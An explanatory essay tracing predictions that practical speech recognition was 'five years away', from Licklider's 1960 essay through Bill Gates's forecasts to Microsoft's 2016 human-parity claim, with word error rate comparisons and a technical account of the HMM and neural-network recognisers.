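# "Speech recognition is always five years away": the predictions, the outcome and the lessons drawn

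## Where does "five years away" come from, and who said it before 1990?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns spoken words into text. In 1952 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had a machine, built from electronic circuits, that could recognise spoken digits. By 1960 researchers were discussing machines that would take dictation, which means writing down whatever a person says rather than responding to a few fixed commands. Personal computer software that could take dictation at a natural speaking pace went on sale in 1997. In the decades between, so many people predicted its arrival that "speech recognition is always five years away" became a standing joke in the field. According to the joke, experts kept predicting success within five years and repeated the prediction whenever the date passed.

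The sentence has no known author, but others have made similar remarks. Diane Crawford, editor of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote in 2000 that speech technology had been on the threshold of "emerging" for many years. In a comment on Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* (2010), a reader wrote that, according to Bill Gates of Microsoft, speech would reach the PC "in two to three years, since 1997". Others continued to use the five-year figure seriously. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, by the British speech researcher Roger Moore, reports that Microsoft's Xuedong Huang said in December 2015 that computers were less than five years from understanding people perfectly.

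### Measuring errors and sorting forecasts

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of words it substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please send the signed contract to our office by Friday", which is ten words, and the recogniser produces "please send the signed contact to office by the Friday", it has replaced "contract" with "contact", dropped "our" and added "the". The WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Even at 5%, somebody has to find and fix about fifteen mistakes on a 300-word page.

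Forecasts about speech tend to combine several claims: that speech input will be a standard feature of computers (availability), that machines will transcribe speech about as well as people do (accuracy), and that people will speak to computers instead of typing (replacement). In 1998, the managers of Dragon Systems, a Massachusetts maker of dictation software, predicted that within five years a computer without voice recognition would seem as primitive as one without a mouse. According to *Enter the Dragon*, Garfinkel's magazine profile of the company, they also expected people to dictate letters and e-mail as easily as they talk on the phone. If every new computer had come with a recogniser by 2003 but nearly every owner had gone on typing, Dragon would have been right about availability but wrong about replacement.

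The claim that speech will replace writing is older than the computer. In 1911 a former mayor of Kingston, Jamaica, wrote to Thomas Edison that "the days of sitting down and writing one's thoughts are now over". Joho the Blog's *When Edison chose not to invent speech-to-text tech* (2018) explains that the prediction depended on Edison first turning his voice recorder into a device that transcribed what it recorded.

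### Licklider's five years

The five-year figure goes back at least to March 1960, when J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later ran the US Defense Department's computer research office, published his influential essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Licklider (1960) argued that people and computers would soon think together in real time, and asked what equipment they would need. One candidate was speech, largely because nobody could take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. Licklider thought a useful recogniser would need about 2,000 words, half basic English and half technical terms. Acousticians and linguists agreed that nobody could build one yet, but there were "several organizations that would happily undertake" the job "on a five-year basis", provided that the speaker talked clearly, in dictation style and without an unusual accent.

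In that sentence, five years is the length of the contract under which certain organisations would want to work on the problem. Organisations that hope for funding have some reason to keep the term short, and their offer to try is weaker than a prediction of success.

In the next paragraph, Licklider recalled that only two or three years earlier, recognition of sizeable vocabularies had seemed ten or fifteen years away. Computers had made researchers more optimistic. They could speed up the study of speech, and a fair number of researchers had begun to feel that clever programs might work without much knowledge of speech. Together these considerations brought the time needed for "practically significant speech recognition down to perhaps five years". Licklider added that these were the same five years as the contract term, which thus became an estimate. Licklider attributed the optimism to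 "some quarters" and neither fully endorsed it nor disagreed with it. Crawford's editorial says Licklider estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, which is a fair reading of the last sentence but omits the "perhaps" and the "some quarters".

It probably matters that five was a convenient number. Elsewhere in the essay, Licklider allowed "say, five years" for a much larger project, developing the whole partnership of people and computers, and fifteen years to enjoy it, then remarked that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The older estimate, which Licklider treated as overtaken, gave a date between 1967 and 1973, which was also too early but closer.

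At least one person, the computer designer Gordon Bell, drew the opposite conclusion that year. After a year of speech research he left to build computers, expecting no useful progress for twenty years. Bell and Gray (1997) tell the story in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* and judge that even this was too optimistic by a factor of almost two. This recollection from 37 years later deserves less weight than a printed forecast, although Bell and Gray also concede in the same chapter that Bell's other forecasts about speech tended to be optimistic.

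### The sceptics of the 1960s

In March 1965, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a much gloomier view in *Machine recognition of human language*, a long survey of the field by staff writer Nilo Lindgren. No machine could yet handle continuous speech, in which words run together without pauses, and Lindgren thought one was unlikely to appear before the end of the decade.

Lindgren also traced the earlier confidence to a belief, held by researchers from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, that automatic recognition would quickly follow once they could break the sound of speech into its basic parts. The 1952 Bell machine seemed to support this belief. It identified digits with 97 to 99% accuracy for a speaker to whom engineers had adjusted the circuit, but with only 50 to 60% accuracy for anyone else. Running speech was harder still, because the same sound varied from speaker to speaker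 and even with one speaker's mood, so the machine had no way to choose between two plausible readings. Peter Denes and D. B. Fry got a more promising result in 1959, when they gave a recogniser statistics on which sounds tend to follow which. Its accuracy on whole words doubled, although it became little better at identifying single sounds.

Two years after the survey, Science News described a new IBM device that recognized the words "one" through "nine", and called it "still a long way" from a computer that could understand sentences.

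Some forecasters remained optimistic. Harry Olson, who headed speech research at the electronics company RCA, wrote in 1962 that there was "no doubt" that machines for turning speech into text would reach the market, because all the significant steps had been made. He was writing for a journal issue that looked fifty years ahead, and his forecast came true within that period, since dictation software was on sale by 1997. His claim that the significant steps had already been made now looks wrong. Bell and Gray report that a panel of experts polled for the US Navy's supply command in 1969 gave more specific dates. The panel expected computers to interpret simple spoken sentences by 1975, and some form of voice input and output to be in common use by 1978 at the latest.

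That same year John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America that became the field's best-known criticism from within. Pierce wrote that "General-purpose speech recognition seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition is "severely limited" (quoted in slides from the engineering society IEEE, 2021). He argued that people recognise an utterance "because they have a general sense of what a conversation is about" (quoted by Moore) and guess the rest. Sadaoki Furui's Japanese retrospective, also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), gives Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce inferred that a general recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He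 also called the existing research a deception and a waste of money. According to Furui, this judgement halted speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories until some years later, when it resumed under a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Lindgren named a date and was right, but Pierce named none, so only his reasoning can be tested, and it was partly right. Jim and Janet Baker, the couple who founded Dragon, built their first recogniser in the 1970s without grammar rules or stored knowledge about the world. It relied on the probability of particular words following one another in English. This is nothing like a native speaker's intelligence, but it is a crude way of guessing from context, and Pierce was right that listening for sounds alone would not be enough.

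### ARPA's programme and the Harpy system

The next five-year figure dates from 1971, when a study group that included Licklider recommended that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) fund five years of work on machines that understand connected speech. Raj Reddy, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University was one of the contractors, later wrote that the field then had an "almost total lack of experience" with such systems. The group specified what would count as success, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system, first shown in September 1976, met those terms. In the table, the wording of the targets comes from Moore and the results come from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

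| | Target of 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | many, cooperative, with slight tuning for each | men and women, with sound templates for each speaker |
| Task | narrow, with an artificial syntax | requests to a document retrieval system |
| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | a few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions per second | about ten times faster than required |

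Semantic error is different from WER. It measures how often the machine gets the meaning of a request wrong, so a system that misses a "the" but fetches the right documents has made no semantic error. Garfinkel, like others who retell the story, shortens the target to 90% accuracy, which makes it sound more like a target for transcription than it was. (Harpy's WER on the same task was 3%.)

Reddy, who had an obvious interest in saying so, presented the programme as a rare case in AI of a five-year forecast that came true on schedule. The claim is correct when measured against the written targets, but those targets did not describe dictation.

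Harpy's builders compiled its vocabulary, grammar and pronunciations in advance into a single network, in which every path was a sentence the system would accept. When someone spoke, the program moved through the network from left to right, keeping only the handful of paths that best matched the sound so far. This made the search fast, but it also meant that Harpy could only output sentences already in the network. That restriction was tolerable for requests to a document system, but a person dictating a letter may say nearly anything.

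Other results from the same laboratory show how much the restrictions improved accuracy. Hearsay-II, Harpy's sister system, misunderstood 16% of test sentences under the simple grammar that Harpy used and 26% under a more complex one. An earlier system, Hearsay-I, had a WER of 7% on chess moves, for which its builders had trained it carefully, and 45% across a wider range of tasks. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's method needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, but he thought better storage could solve this.

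Magerman (1994) was less kind, writing in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* that Harpy satisfied the letter of the ARPA contract but violated its spirit, since the approach failed once the vocabulary and subject matter grew. Dennis Klatt, who had sat on the original study group, complained in 1977 that after three million dollars and five years the best system "turns out to be a one-man-year Ph.D. thesis". Magerman even says that the programme brought automatic speech recognition no closer. That seems too harsh, given that Carnegie Mellon also produced the Bakers' statistical recogniser in those years, an early use of the hidden Markov models on which the field later settled.

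### The voice typewriters

At the end of the 1970s, the speech recognisers that people bought were for commands. *Computers learn to talk*, a newspaper article of June 1979, reported that Threshold Technology of New Jersey had sold more than 500 systems, mostly to factories where inspectors with their hands full called out "pass" or "fail". The Navy's panel had expected voice input and output to be in common use by then. Speak & Spell, a talking toy that Texas Instruments launched in 1978, perhaps supports the forecast for output, but not for input.

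The goal in the 1980s was the voice typewriter, a machine that would type whatever an office worker said. That decade's promises are harder to trace to a name and a year than its products are to date, and a promise without a date cannot be checked. The products do show roughly how far off the goal was.

IBM had worked on speech recognition the longest. The Bakers worked there from 1975 to 1979 and wrote a program that recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence. Garfinkel reports that when they pressed to try something simpler with real users, management told them they were being premature.

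Two start-ups, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence and Dragon, followed in 1982. Kurzweil's software had a vocabulary of 1,000 words by 1985 and 20,000 by 1987, according to *Mispredicted Words, Mispredicted Futures* (2010). That took the industry past Licklider's 2,000 words some twenty years after 1965, but users still had to pause after each word. The Bakers ran Dragon from their living room. Jim Baker demonstrated a recogniser for separate words on a personal computer in April 1983, and for the rest of the decade the company supported itself with narrower jobs, such as an audit in which Xerox staff counted 2.2 million parts by voice. In 1987 the British electronics firm Plessey pulled out of a project to build a "speech input word processor".

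Dragon's general dictation program, DragonDictate, arrived in 1990. Many people could enter text with it faster than they could type, and disabled users took to it at once, but it failed to reach the general market because nobody enjoyed pausing between words. Customers wanted continuous dictation. Garfinkel writes that everybody in the business knew such a product was "at least five years away, maybe even a decade". In late 1993 the Bakers disagreed. They calculated from the rate at which computer speed and memory were improving that the best desktop machines would be able to do the job within a few years. As late as the autumn of 1995, pundits were still saying that it would take until 2000 or longer. Dragon shipped its continuous product in June 1997, less than four years after the Bakers made their calculation, so "five years away" was too pessimistic on that occasion.

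## What did Bill Gates actually predict?

On 1 October 1997, four months after Dragon released its continuous dictation software, Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted that speech recognition would be a standard part of how people use computers within ten years. Five days later he predicted that it would reach the PC within five years. In his best-documented forecasts, Gates usually predicted that speech would become a normal feature of computers, and sometimes that it would work well. In 2008 he predicted that it would overtake typing, but only for searches. Bloggers have collected his forecasts as evidence that he kept promising the end of the keyboard, but most of the remarks were milder than that.

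### Eight forecasts, 1987 to 2008

The earliest prediction appeared in January 1987, when the magazine *Omni* asked 14 "great minds" to describe the world twenty years later. Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates* (2012) reprints much of his answer. Gates expected to wake up, say "Show me some nice Da Vinci stuff" and see the pictures on his ceiling, which would be a high-resolution display.

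In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, Gates wrote that voice recognition already worked for a few fixed commands such as "Call my sister", but that deciphering an arbitrary sentence was much harder and would become possible in the next ten years. In the same passage, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he also predicted that people would hold conversations with their televisions and PCs, but only "eventually".

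Schreiber, in *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*, quotes Gates as saying on 1 October 1997 that within ten years people would "not only be using the keyboard and the mouse", because "we will have perfected speech recognition" well enough to make it standard. Five days later, at a conference held by the research firm Gartner, Gates told the audience that they would not recognise the PC in five years, partly because it would have speech in its interface (Gates, 1997, *Remarks by Bill Gates*). The two timelines need not conflict, since a feature can enter Windows years before it works well enough for most people to want it.

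At Gartner, Gates also said it was "disappointing how little progress there's been" in speech recognition. Demonstrations had been great ten years earlier, he said, but nobody had put together a good system. Dragon and IBM, however, had both begun selling continuous dictation that summer. Gates expected improvement partly because of hardware. He thought processors had to double in power before speech would even be "on the edge" of what they could do.

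His next forecasts were looser. At MIT in April 1999, he predicted "big progress" in speech, vision and motion over the next decade, according to MIT News' *Gates sees personal data, telepresence as future software issues*. Two years later, at CHI, a conference for researchers who study how people use computers, he called handwriting and speech "the holy grails of user interface" and expected both to become mainstream within five to ten years (Gates, 2001, *Remarks by Bill Gates*).

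Only second-hand accounts exist of a talk Gates gave in Singapore. IT World Canada, relaying an agency report, wrote that Gates said voice instructions to PCs would become mainstream in three to four years and that the keyboard would remain important. Tan, in *The future of software according to Bill*, gives the same time frame and adds that Gates expected the remaining problems to be solved "by this decade", presumably meaning by its end. The date of the talk comes from Bourne (2005), an audience member who wrote in *Bill Gates in Singapore* on 4 July that it had taken place the week before.

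| Date and venue | Words | Kind of claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987, *Omni* | "we will have serious voice recognition" | availability | 2007 | Roughly right: Windows Vista took dictation |
| 1995, *The Road Ahead* | "in the next 10 years this too will become possible" | accuracy | 2005 | Right for transcribing an arbitrary sentence, wrong for understanding one |
| 1 October 1997 | "a standard part of the interface" | availability and accuracy | 2007 | Right that Windows would include it, wrong about "perfected" |
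| 6 October 1997, Gartner Symposium, Orlando | "speech will have come into the interface" | availability | 2002 | Right, with Office XP and Windows XP in 2001 |
| 13 April 1999, MIT | "In the next decade I see big progress" | accuracy | 2009 | Too vague to score |
| 2 April 2001, CHI, Seattle | "into the mainstream in the next five to ten years" | availability | 2006 to 2011 | Right if "mainstream" means supplied with Windows, wrong if it means that most PC users spoke to their machines |
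| About 1 July 2005, Singapore | "mainstream in three to four years" (a reporter's paraphrase) | availability | 2008 to 2009 | As for CHI |
| 21 February 2008, Carnegie Mellon | "more searches done through speech than through the keyboard" | replacement, for searches | 2013 | Wrong |

### What Microsoft shipped

Microsoft beat the five-year deadline set in 1997 by about a year. According to Microsoft's *Our first ASR system*, the company supplied its speech engine with Windows 2000, Office XP and Windows XP. Office XP, released in 2001, let people use speech for ordinary office work in English, Chinese and Japanese.

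The software had separate modes for dictation and commands. The company split them after tests in which people tried to do both at once, said "bold" to change the formatting, and found the word "Bold" typed into their text. Microsoft (2001) recommended a headset and said that dictation was meant for poor typists, people with repetitive stress injuries, and those writing in Chinese or Japanese, who had to type words phonetically and then convert them into characters. Xuedong Huang, who ran the company's speech group, found speaking two to three times faster than typing this way when he wrote to friends and family in China. A skilled typist of English had much less to gain. In another article, Microsoft (2001), Huang called the software "version 1 of an emerging technology".

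Reviewers agreed that it was an early version. After an hour of training, the New Zealand Herald's reviewer found that the program got about 60% of words right, which implies a WER of at least 40%. It transcribed the newspaper's name as "The museum terawatt". The reviewer had a British accent and a severe cold, so this was not a fair test of accuracy, although some customers would also have accents or colds. Cherry (2001), in *Hearing Voices*, dictated a short article, left the false starts in the published text, and concluded that he was not ready to give up his keyboard.

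Many owners never tried the speech recognition in Office. In August 2001, Microsoft (2001) conceded that millions of PC users "may not know" that they could talk to Office. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* reports that industry observers considered the feature a test version because users still needed a mouse to navigate and make corrections.

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, had an improved recogniser that worked without a mouse. According to Microsoft's *billg demo day* (2005), Gates had tried it in November 2005, dictated several paragraphs and called the accuracy "quite good". So the half of his ten-year forecast that concerned availability also came true, eight months early.

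Gates admitted that October that speech recognition was not widely used. Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about Speech Recognition* quotes an interviewer from the technology site CNET, who remarked that hardly anyone talked about Vista's speech features. Gates replied that in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a feature that millions love can still be obscure. For everyone else, he said, the keyboard "has worked so well" that manufacturers were putting it into phones. He had predicted in Singapore that voice instructions would become mainstream, and less than two years remained of the time he had allowed.

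Microsoft judged his prediction more generously. In the company's *Spread the Word* (2009), Zig Serafin, the head of its speech group, said, "Bill Gates articulated this vision a decade ago, and we're seeing it happen today". By then Serafin was talking mainly about phones, cars and online services.

### The Carnegie Mellon talk and its headlines

On 21 February 2008, Gates spoke to about 1,200 people at Carnegie Mellon University, the last stop of a farewell tour before he gave up full-time work at Microsoft. In *College Tour*, Gates (2008) introduced new ways to control computers by saying "I'm not saying that the keyboard goes away". He called the keyboard "a very nice way" of working with text when people had their hands free and a table to put it on, and said touch, pens, speech and cameras would "complement" it. He joked that computer scientists had been a little optimistic about speech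 and had missed the date only "by a couple of decades or so".

Gates then forecast that within five years people would do more searches by speech than by keyboard. He said recognition had now "hit that magic threshold", and his evidence came from Tellme, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. Tellme handled the vast majority of telephone directory assistance requests in the United States, and its engineers kept retraining the software on what it got right and wrong.

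In an interview with the news site ZDNet, reproduced in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, Gates used "magic threshold" to mean a harder test, the point at which speech works better than the keyboard. He said speech had not reached it and that it was "hard to pick a date" when it would. He still expected speech to go mainstream "somewhere over the next decade", as the main input method on a phone and one of several at a desk, along with keyboard and pen.

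That distinction is the weak point of the 2008 forecast. People who call directory assistance have no keyboard, so their calls show that the software can handle a request for a business, but not that people who can type would rather speak. Within days, Daniel Hong, an analyst at the research firm Datamonitor, made much the same objection, saying he did not expect people who could type on a keyboard to search by speech. His colleague Ri Pierce-Grove thought the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages for people to abandon them, though she expected speech to become more important for searches on phones.

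Both comments appeared in Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, which opened with the claim that Gates had predicted people would "discard their keyboards" within five years, almost the opposite of what he had said. The Associated Press (2008) was more accurate. It reported that people would "increasingly" use speech or touch screens "rather than keyboards", and it gave the search forecast correctly, but it left out the disclaimer. Editors then put their own headlines on the agency's text, from Gulf News' *Microsoft will focus on voice and touch screens* to CBS News' *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards*. Anyone who read only the CBS headline would have thought the prediction was that all typing would be replaced.

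Gates had encouraged this a little. In January, he opened the Consumer Electronics Show and declared that the "first digital decade", centred on the keyboard and mouse, was over, The Irish Times reported in *Gates delivers last CES keynote address*. iTnews' *Gates talks up voice recognition*, an account of a talk in Beijing, gives a stronger version of his views, that the keyboard "will give way" to speech in the next few years. The wording is the reporter's, and it deserves some caution after the coverage of Carnegie Mellon.

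### Matthew Paul Thomas's list

By 2008 Gates's forecasts were a running joke among bloggers, largely because one of them, Matthew Paul Thomas, had published a collection of Gates's statements since 1997 about speech in December 2005. Tilkov (2005) quotes the summary, which starts "Speech recognition in computers will become mainstream by 2007. Or by 2002", goes through 18 target dates, and ends "You can count on it."

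Other bloggers shared the post. Jain (2005), in *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, linked to it on 30 December, commenting that the technology was making progress "but not fast enough". Schreiber copied its first quotation in January. Two years later, on the day after the Carnegie Mellon talk, the technology blog Techdirt referred its readers to the list.

Thomas was right that the dates were inconsistent. Of the 18 targets, one is a product, Windows XP, and the other 17 are years, including eleven different years between 2001 and 2015. The first two entries, 2007 and 2002, fit remarks that Gates made five days apart in October 1997. But only seven of the 18 targets had come due when Thomas wrote, even counting 2005 itself, so the list was better evidence that Gates was inconsistent than that he was wrong.

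Using the word "mainstream" for both dates also makes them look like two guesses at the same event. In October 1997, Gates predicted that speech would enter the PC's interface by 2002, and it did. His prediction for 2007 was more demanding.

Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) went further. It said the earliest forecasts on the list predicted that speech would surpass keyboards within a decade, then quoted Gates's sentence of 1 October 1997, which contains the words "not only". A reader pointed out the same evening that Gates was talking about using both speech and keyboards.

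The eight forecasts in the table do not quite fit the joke, in which success always stays the same distance away. Gates allowed twenty years in 1987, ten in 1995 and three or four in 2005, and five of the eight deadlines fall between 2005 and 2009. He named 2007 in both 1987 and 1997. Thomas's longer list is more erratic. The Carnegie Mellon forecast moved the date to 2013, but by then Gates was predicting something else.

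### Colleagues, rivals and money

At least one of Gates's rivals was bolder. David Nahamoo, IBM's top speech researcher, told Business Week in February 1998: "Without question, 1998 will be the year of natural-language products". He meant programs that understand sentences as people speak them, without a special vocabulary. *Let's Talk!* (Gross, Judge and colleagues, 1998) also quoted Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, who warned that a dictation program's error rate shot up from 10% to 50% when it had to follow a lively debate. MIT had a telephone service that could answer freely worded questions, but only about the weather, and it was not yet a commercial product. Nahamoo later led IBM's "superhuman" speech recognition project. By then he listed noise and accents among the obstacles and said there was still "no good model for spontaneous conversation" (InternetNews, *IBM Wants You to Talk to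 Your Devices*).

Jim Gray, a researcher at Microsoft, was more cautious than Gates. In June 1999, two months after Gates spoke at MIT, Gray published his Turing Award lecture. *What Next?* (Gray, 1999) set out a dozen long-range research goals, including building machines that hear as well as people do. Gray wanted goals that nobody yet knew how to reach, and he estimated that research ideas typically take ten years to become products. The two men were not contradicting each other, since a company can put a recogniser into Windows long before it solves Gray's problem, but Gates's date of 2007 for "perfected" speech recognition looks hasty beside Gray's list.

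Alex Acero, a senior speech researcher at Microsoft, said that people had worked on the technology for 40 years and that many had expected faster progress (Microsoft, 2002). He said that people expect to be understood when they ask another person a complex question, and that "we are far from that". This is why the prediction about an arbitrary sentence in *The Road Ahead* was only half right. In *Challenges in Adopting Speech Recognition*, Deng and Huang (2004) called the gap between human and machine performance "very large".

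After the Singapore talk, Acero qualified Gates's forecast. He told IT World Canada that the keyboard was "a very good data entry mechanism" and that desktop dictation would probably be "one of the last places" where speech went mainstream. He saw more promise in hand-held devices and telephone services, where entering data by hand was awkward. Acero gave an order of events but no dates, which made his forecast harder to mock and arguably more useful, since people could use it to decide where to look first.

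Gates had a commercial interest in speech recognition, and he did not hide it. "Now we're betting the company on these natural interface technologies", he told the Gartner audience, adding that if Microsoft was not first to put speech recognition into the operating system, somebody would come along and replace it. In 2004, eWeek reported, he announced a new product, Microsoft Speech Server, in a speech to software developers. By the time of the Singapore talk, the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on speech. He had reason to sound confident, particularly in front of developers whose programs he needed. But the spending suggests that he believed what he said, and nothing in the speeches shows that he chose a date in order to sell software. Gray, Acero and Huang, who also worked for Microsoft, were more careful.

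## How did accurate recognition arrive, and did it replace typing?

When Gates spoke at Carnegie Mellon in 2008, most speech recognisers still used a statistical design introduced in the 1970s. Three years later, a team at Microsoft replaced one part of that design with a neural network, and errors on telephone calls fell by a third. By 2016, the company claimed that its software transcribed such calls as well as professionals did.

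### The older recogniser

Older recognisers first cut a recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and reduced each slice to a short list of numbers describing its mix of low and high frequencies. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a telephone system that used 39 numbers per slice.

The next component was the hidden Markov model (HMM), which represented each speech sound as a sequence of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. The model could stay in one state for several slices, so it could match both long and short versions of a vowel. Each state had a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves that engineers had fitted to example slices, which gave the probability that the state would produce a given new slice. A sound varies with its neighbours, so designers gave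 it different states in different contexts. The telephone system had 9,304 states, each with 40 curves.

A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, and a language model supplied the probability of each sequence of words. For a recording *a*, the program searched for the word sequence *w* with the highest value of

P(*w*) × P(*a* | *w*)

The language model supplied P(*w*). The HMMs and the dictionary supplied P(*a* | *w*), which measures how well the sounds fit the words. One test sentence of the period was "Are there fourteen ships at sea". "Sea" and "see" sound the same, so they fit the recording equally well, and the program could choose correctly only because "at sea" is far more common than "at see". According to *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), the language models of the mid-1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two, but developers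 could draw their statistics from more than 300 million words of text.

### Why conversation was harder

The mixtures worked best on speech that resembled the recordings they were trained on. Dictation software could get closer to this match by having its owner read to it for an hour and wear a headset. In a 1995 test, people read sentences from business news aloud in an office. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 6.6% with a microphone close to the mouth and about 24% with a cheap one. Human listeners, voting in groups of three, had error rates below 1% with both microphones.

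Recognisers made more errors on conversation. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on a set topic, Lippmann gives a WER of 43% for a good recogniser and 4% for human transcribers. Telephone sound was only part of the problem. The researcher Mitch Weintraub had people hold similar conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. The machine's WER was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, although the words were the same.

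Lippmann's comparison also bears on Pierce's 1969 argument that people recognise speech largely by guessing from context. Listeners heard sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", in which context is useless, and got 2% of the random words wrong. A recogniser with a similar vocabulary had a WER of 17% when it had no information about which words tend to follow which, and 3.6% when it had some. The listeners had a quiet room and heard each sentence twice, so Pierce may still be right about his noisy train. But these machines depended on context more than people did, and their main weakness was in telling sounds apart. Lippmann recommended basic research on that weakness.

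The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests in which laboratories' systems transcribed the same recordings. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest word error rate of 13.5% on broadcast news, down from 16.2% a year earlier. Error rates were much higher on telephone conversation. In March 2000, the best single system got 25.4% of words wrong (NIST, 2000). Dragon, whose dictation software had been on sale for almost three years, entered its 1998 research system, which had an error rate of 30.0%.

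A slide from about that time by ISIP, a speech group at Mississippi State University, put the acceptable word error rate at under 10% and warned that error rates in the field were typically two to four times those in evaluations. This partly explains why Gates could see great demonstrations in the 1980s and 1990s and still find the products disappointing.

### Neural networks replace the mixtures

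Researchers had used small neural networks for speech recognition some twenty years earlier. These had a single layer of units between input and output, and they did not improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to replace them. Computers were then too slow to train networks with many layers on large amounts of speech, and the training methods were poor.

A deep neural network did the same job as the mixtures. It took in a slice of sound with its neighbours, often eleven slices in all, and gave the probability of each HMM state. Dividing that probability by the state's overall frequency gave a score the rest of the old recogniser could use. The dictionary, the HMMs and the language model stayed. The old system also supplied the training labels, by marking each slice of the training recordings with its state.

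Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM attribute the improvement partly to how networks and mixtures use their parameters. Training fits each curve in a mixture only to examples from a small region of possible sounds, but it adjusts each connection in a network using much more of the data. A mixture also treats each slice of audio as coming from a single curve, so it handles two simultaneous events poorly, while a network can respond to them with different units.

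In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) showed that deep neural networks could transcribe telephone calls more accurately, cutting WER from 27.4% to 18.5%. Their system, trained on 309 hours of speech, matched an older one that was trained on about 2,000 hours and made several passes over each recording. The table gives this result and three others that Hinton and colleagues collected.

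| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | WER with Gaussian mixtures | WER with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google Voice Input (spoken searches and messages) | 5,870 | about 16% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The gains were uneven, and recognition of YouTube audio remained very poor. But Microsoft's experiments are good evidence that the large gain on telephone calls came from the depth of the network. On another set of Switchboard calls, where the mixtures had a WER of 23.6%, a network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring slices did worse, at 26.0%. Adding the neighbouring slices lowered the WER to 22.4%, and increasing the network to seven layers lowered it to 17.1%. Such networks had first become practical through an elaborate method of preparing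 the layers one at a time, but on this task that method improved the WER by less than one percentage point.

*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) attributes the decade's progress to large transcribed datasets, faster graphics processors, and better learning methods and network designs. Few of those who promised dictation in the 1980s could have predicted when all of these would be available.

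### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In a September 2015 talk at Purdue University, *Progress and Impact of Understanding Spoken Language*, Huang said that computers were "likely only a few years away" from human parity. That December, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft built technology that's better than a human at understanding a conversation* (2016), he said that computers would be as good as humans at understanding the words people say "in the next four to five years". Moore reports a stronger version of this prediction, in which computers would understand people perfectly.

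Ten months later, Microsoft announced that it had matched human accuracy. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used the two-part telephone test from NIST's 2000 evaluation.

| Part of the test | Professional transcribers | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers on an assigned topic) | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome (friends and family, any topic) | 11.3% | 11.0% |

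The usual figure for human error on Switchboard was 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced it to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without comment. As usual, one transcriber typed each call from scratch and a second corrected the transcript while listening to the recording. The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, with one speaker at a time, which made the voices easier to separate but the conversation harder to follow.

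This was a sensible way to measure ordinary commercial work, but it did not measure how well people can transcribe when they try hard. Xiong and colleagues themselves cite error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of similar calls. In March 2017, IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* reported a new record for machines on Switchboard but said that machines had not reached parity, because expert transcribers made fewer errors when IBM asked for high-quality work. Huang later said that four professionals in Australia had reached 5.1% by listening repeatedly and comparing notes. Microsoft also reached 5.1% in 2017, according to Business Insider. A later version of Microsoft's paper has the more cautious title *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and describes its human error rate as one for "commercial bulk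 transcription".

The test also left out most of what makes everyday speech hard to recognize. Business Insider noted that Microsoft had tuned the system for stable landline calls and still had to adapt it to noisy streets and echoing conference rooms. In Synced's *Q&A with Microsoft Chief Speech Scientist Xuedong Huang* (2018), Huang called the achievement "only a tiny milestone" and said the result held only for Switchboard. He listed accents, noise, distance from the microphone and talking speed as remaining problems.

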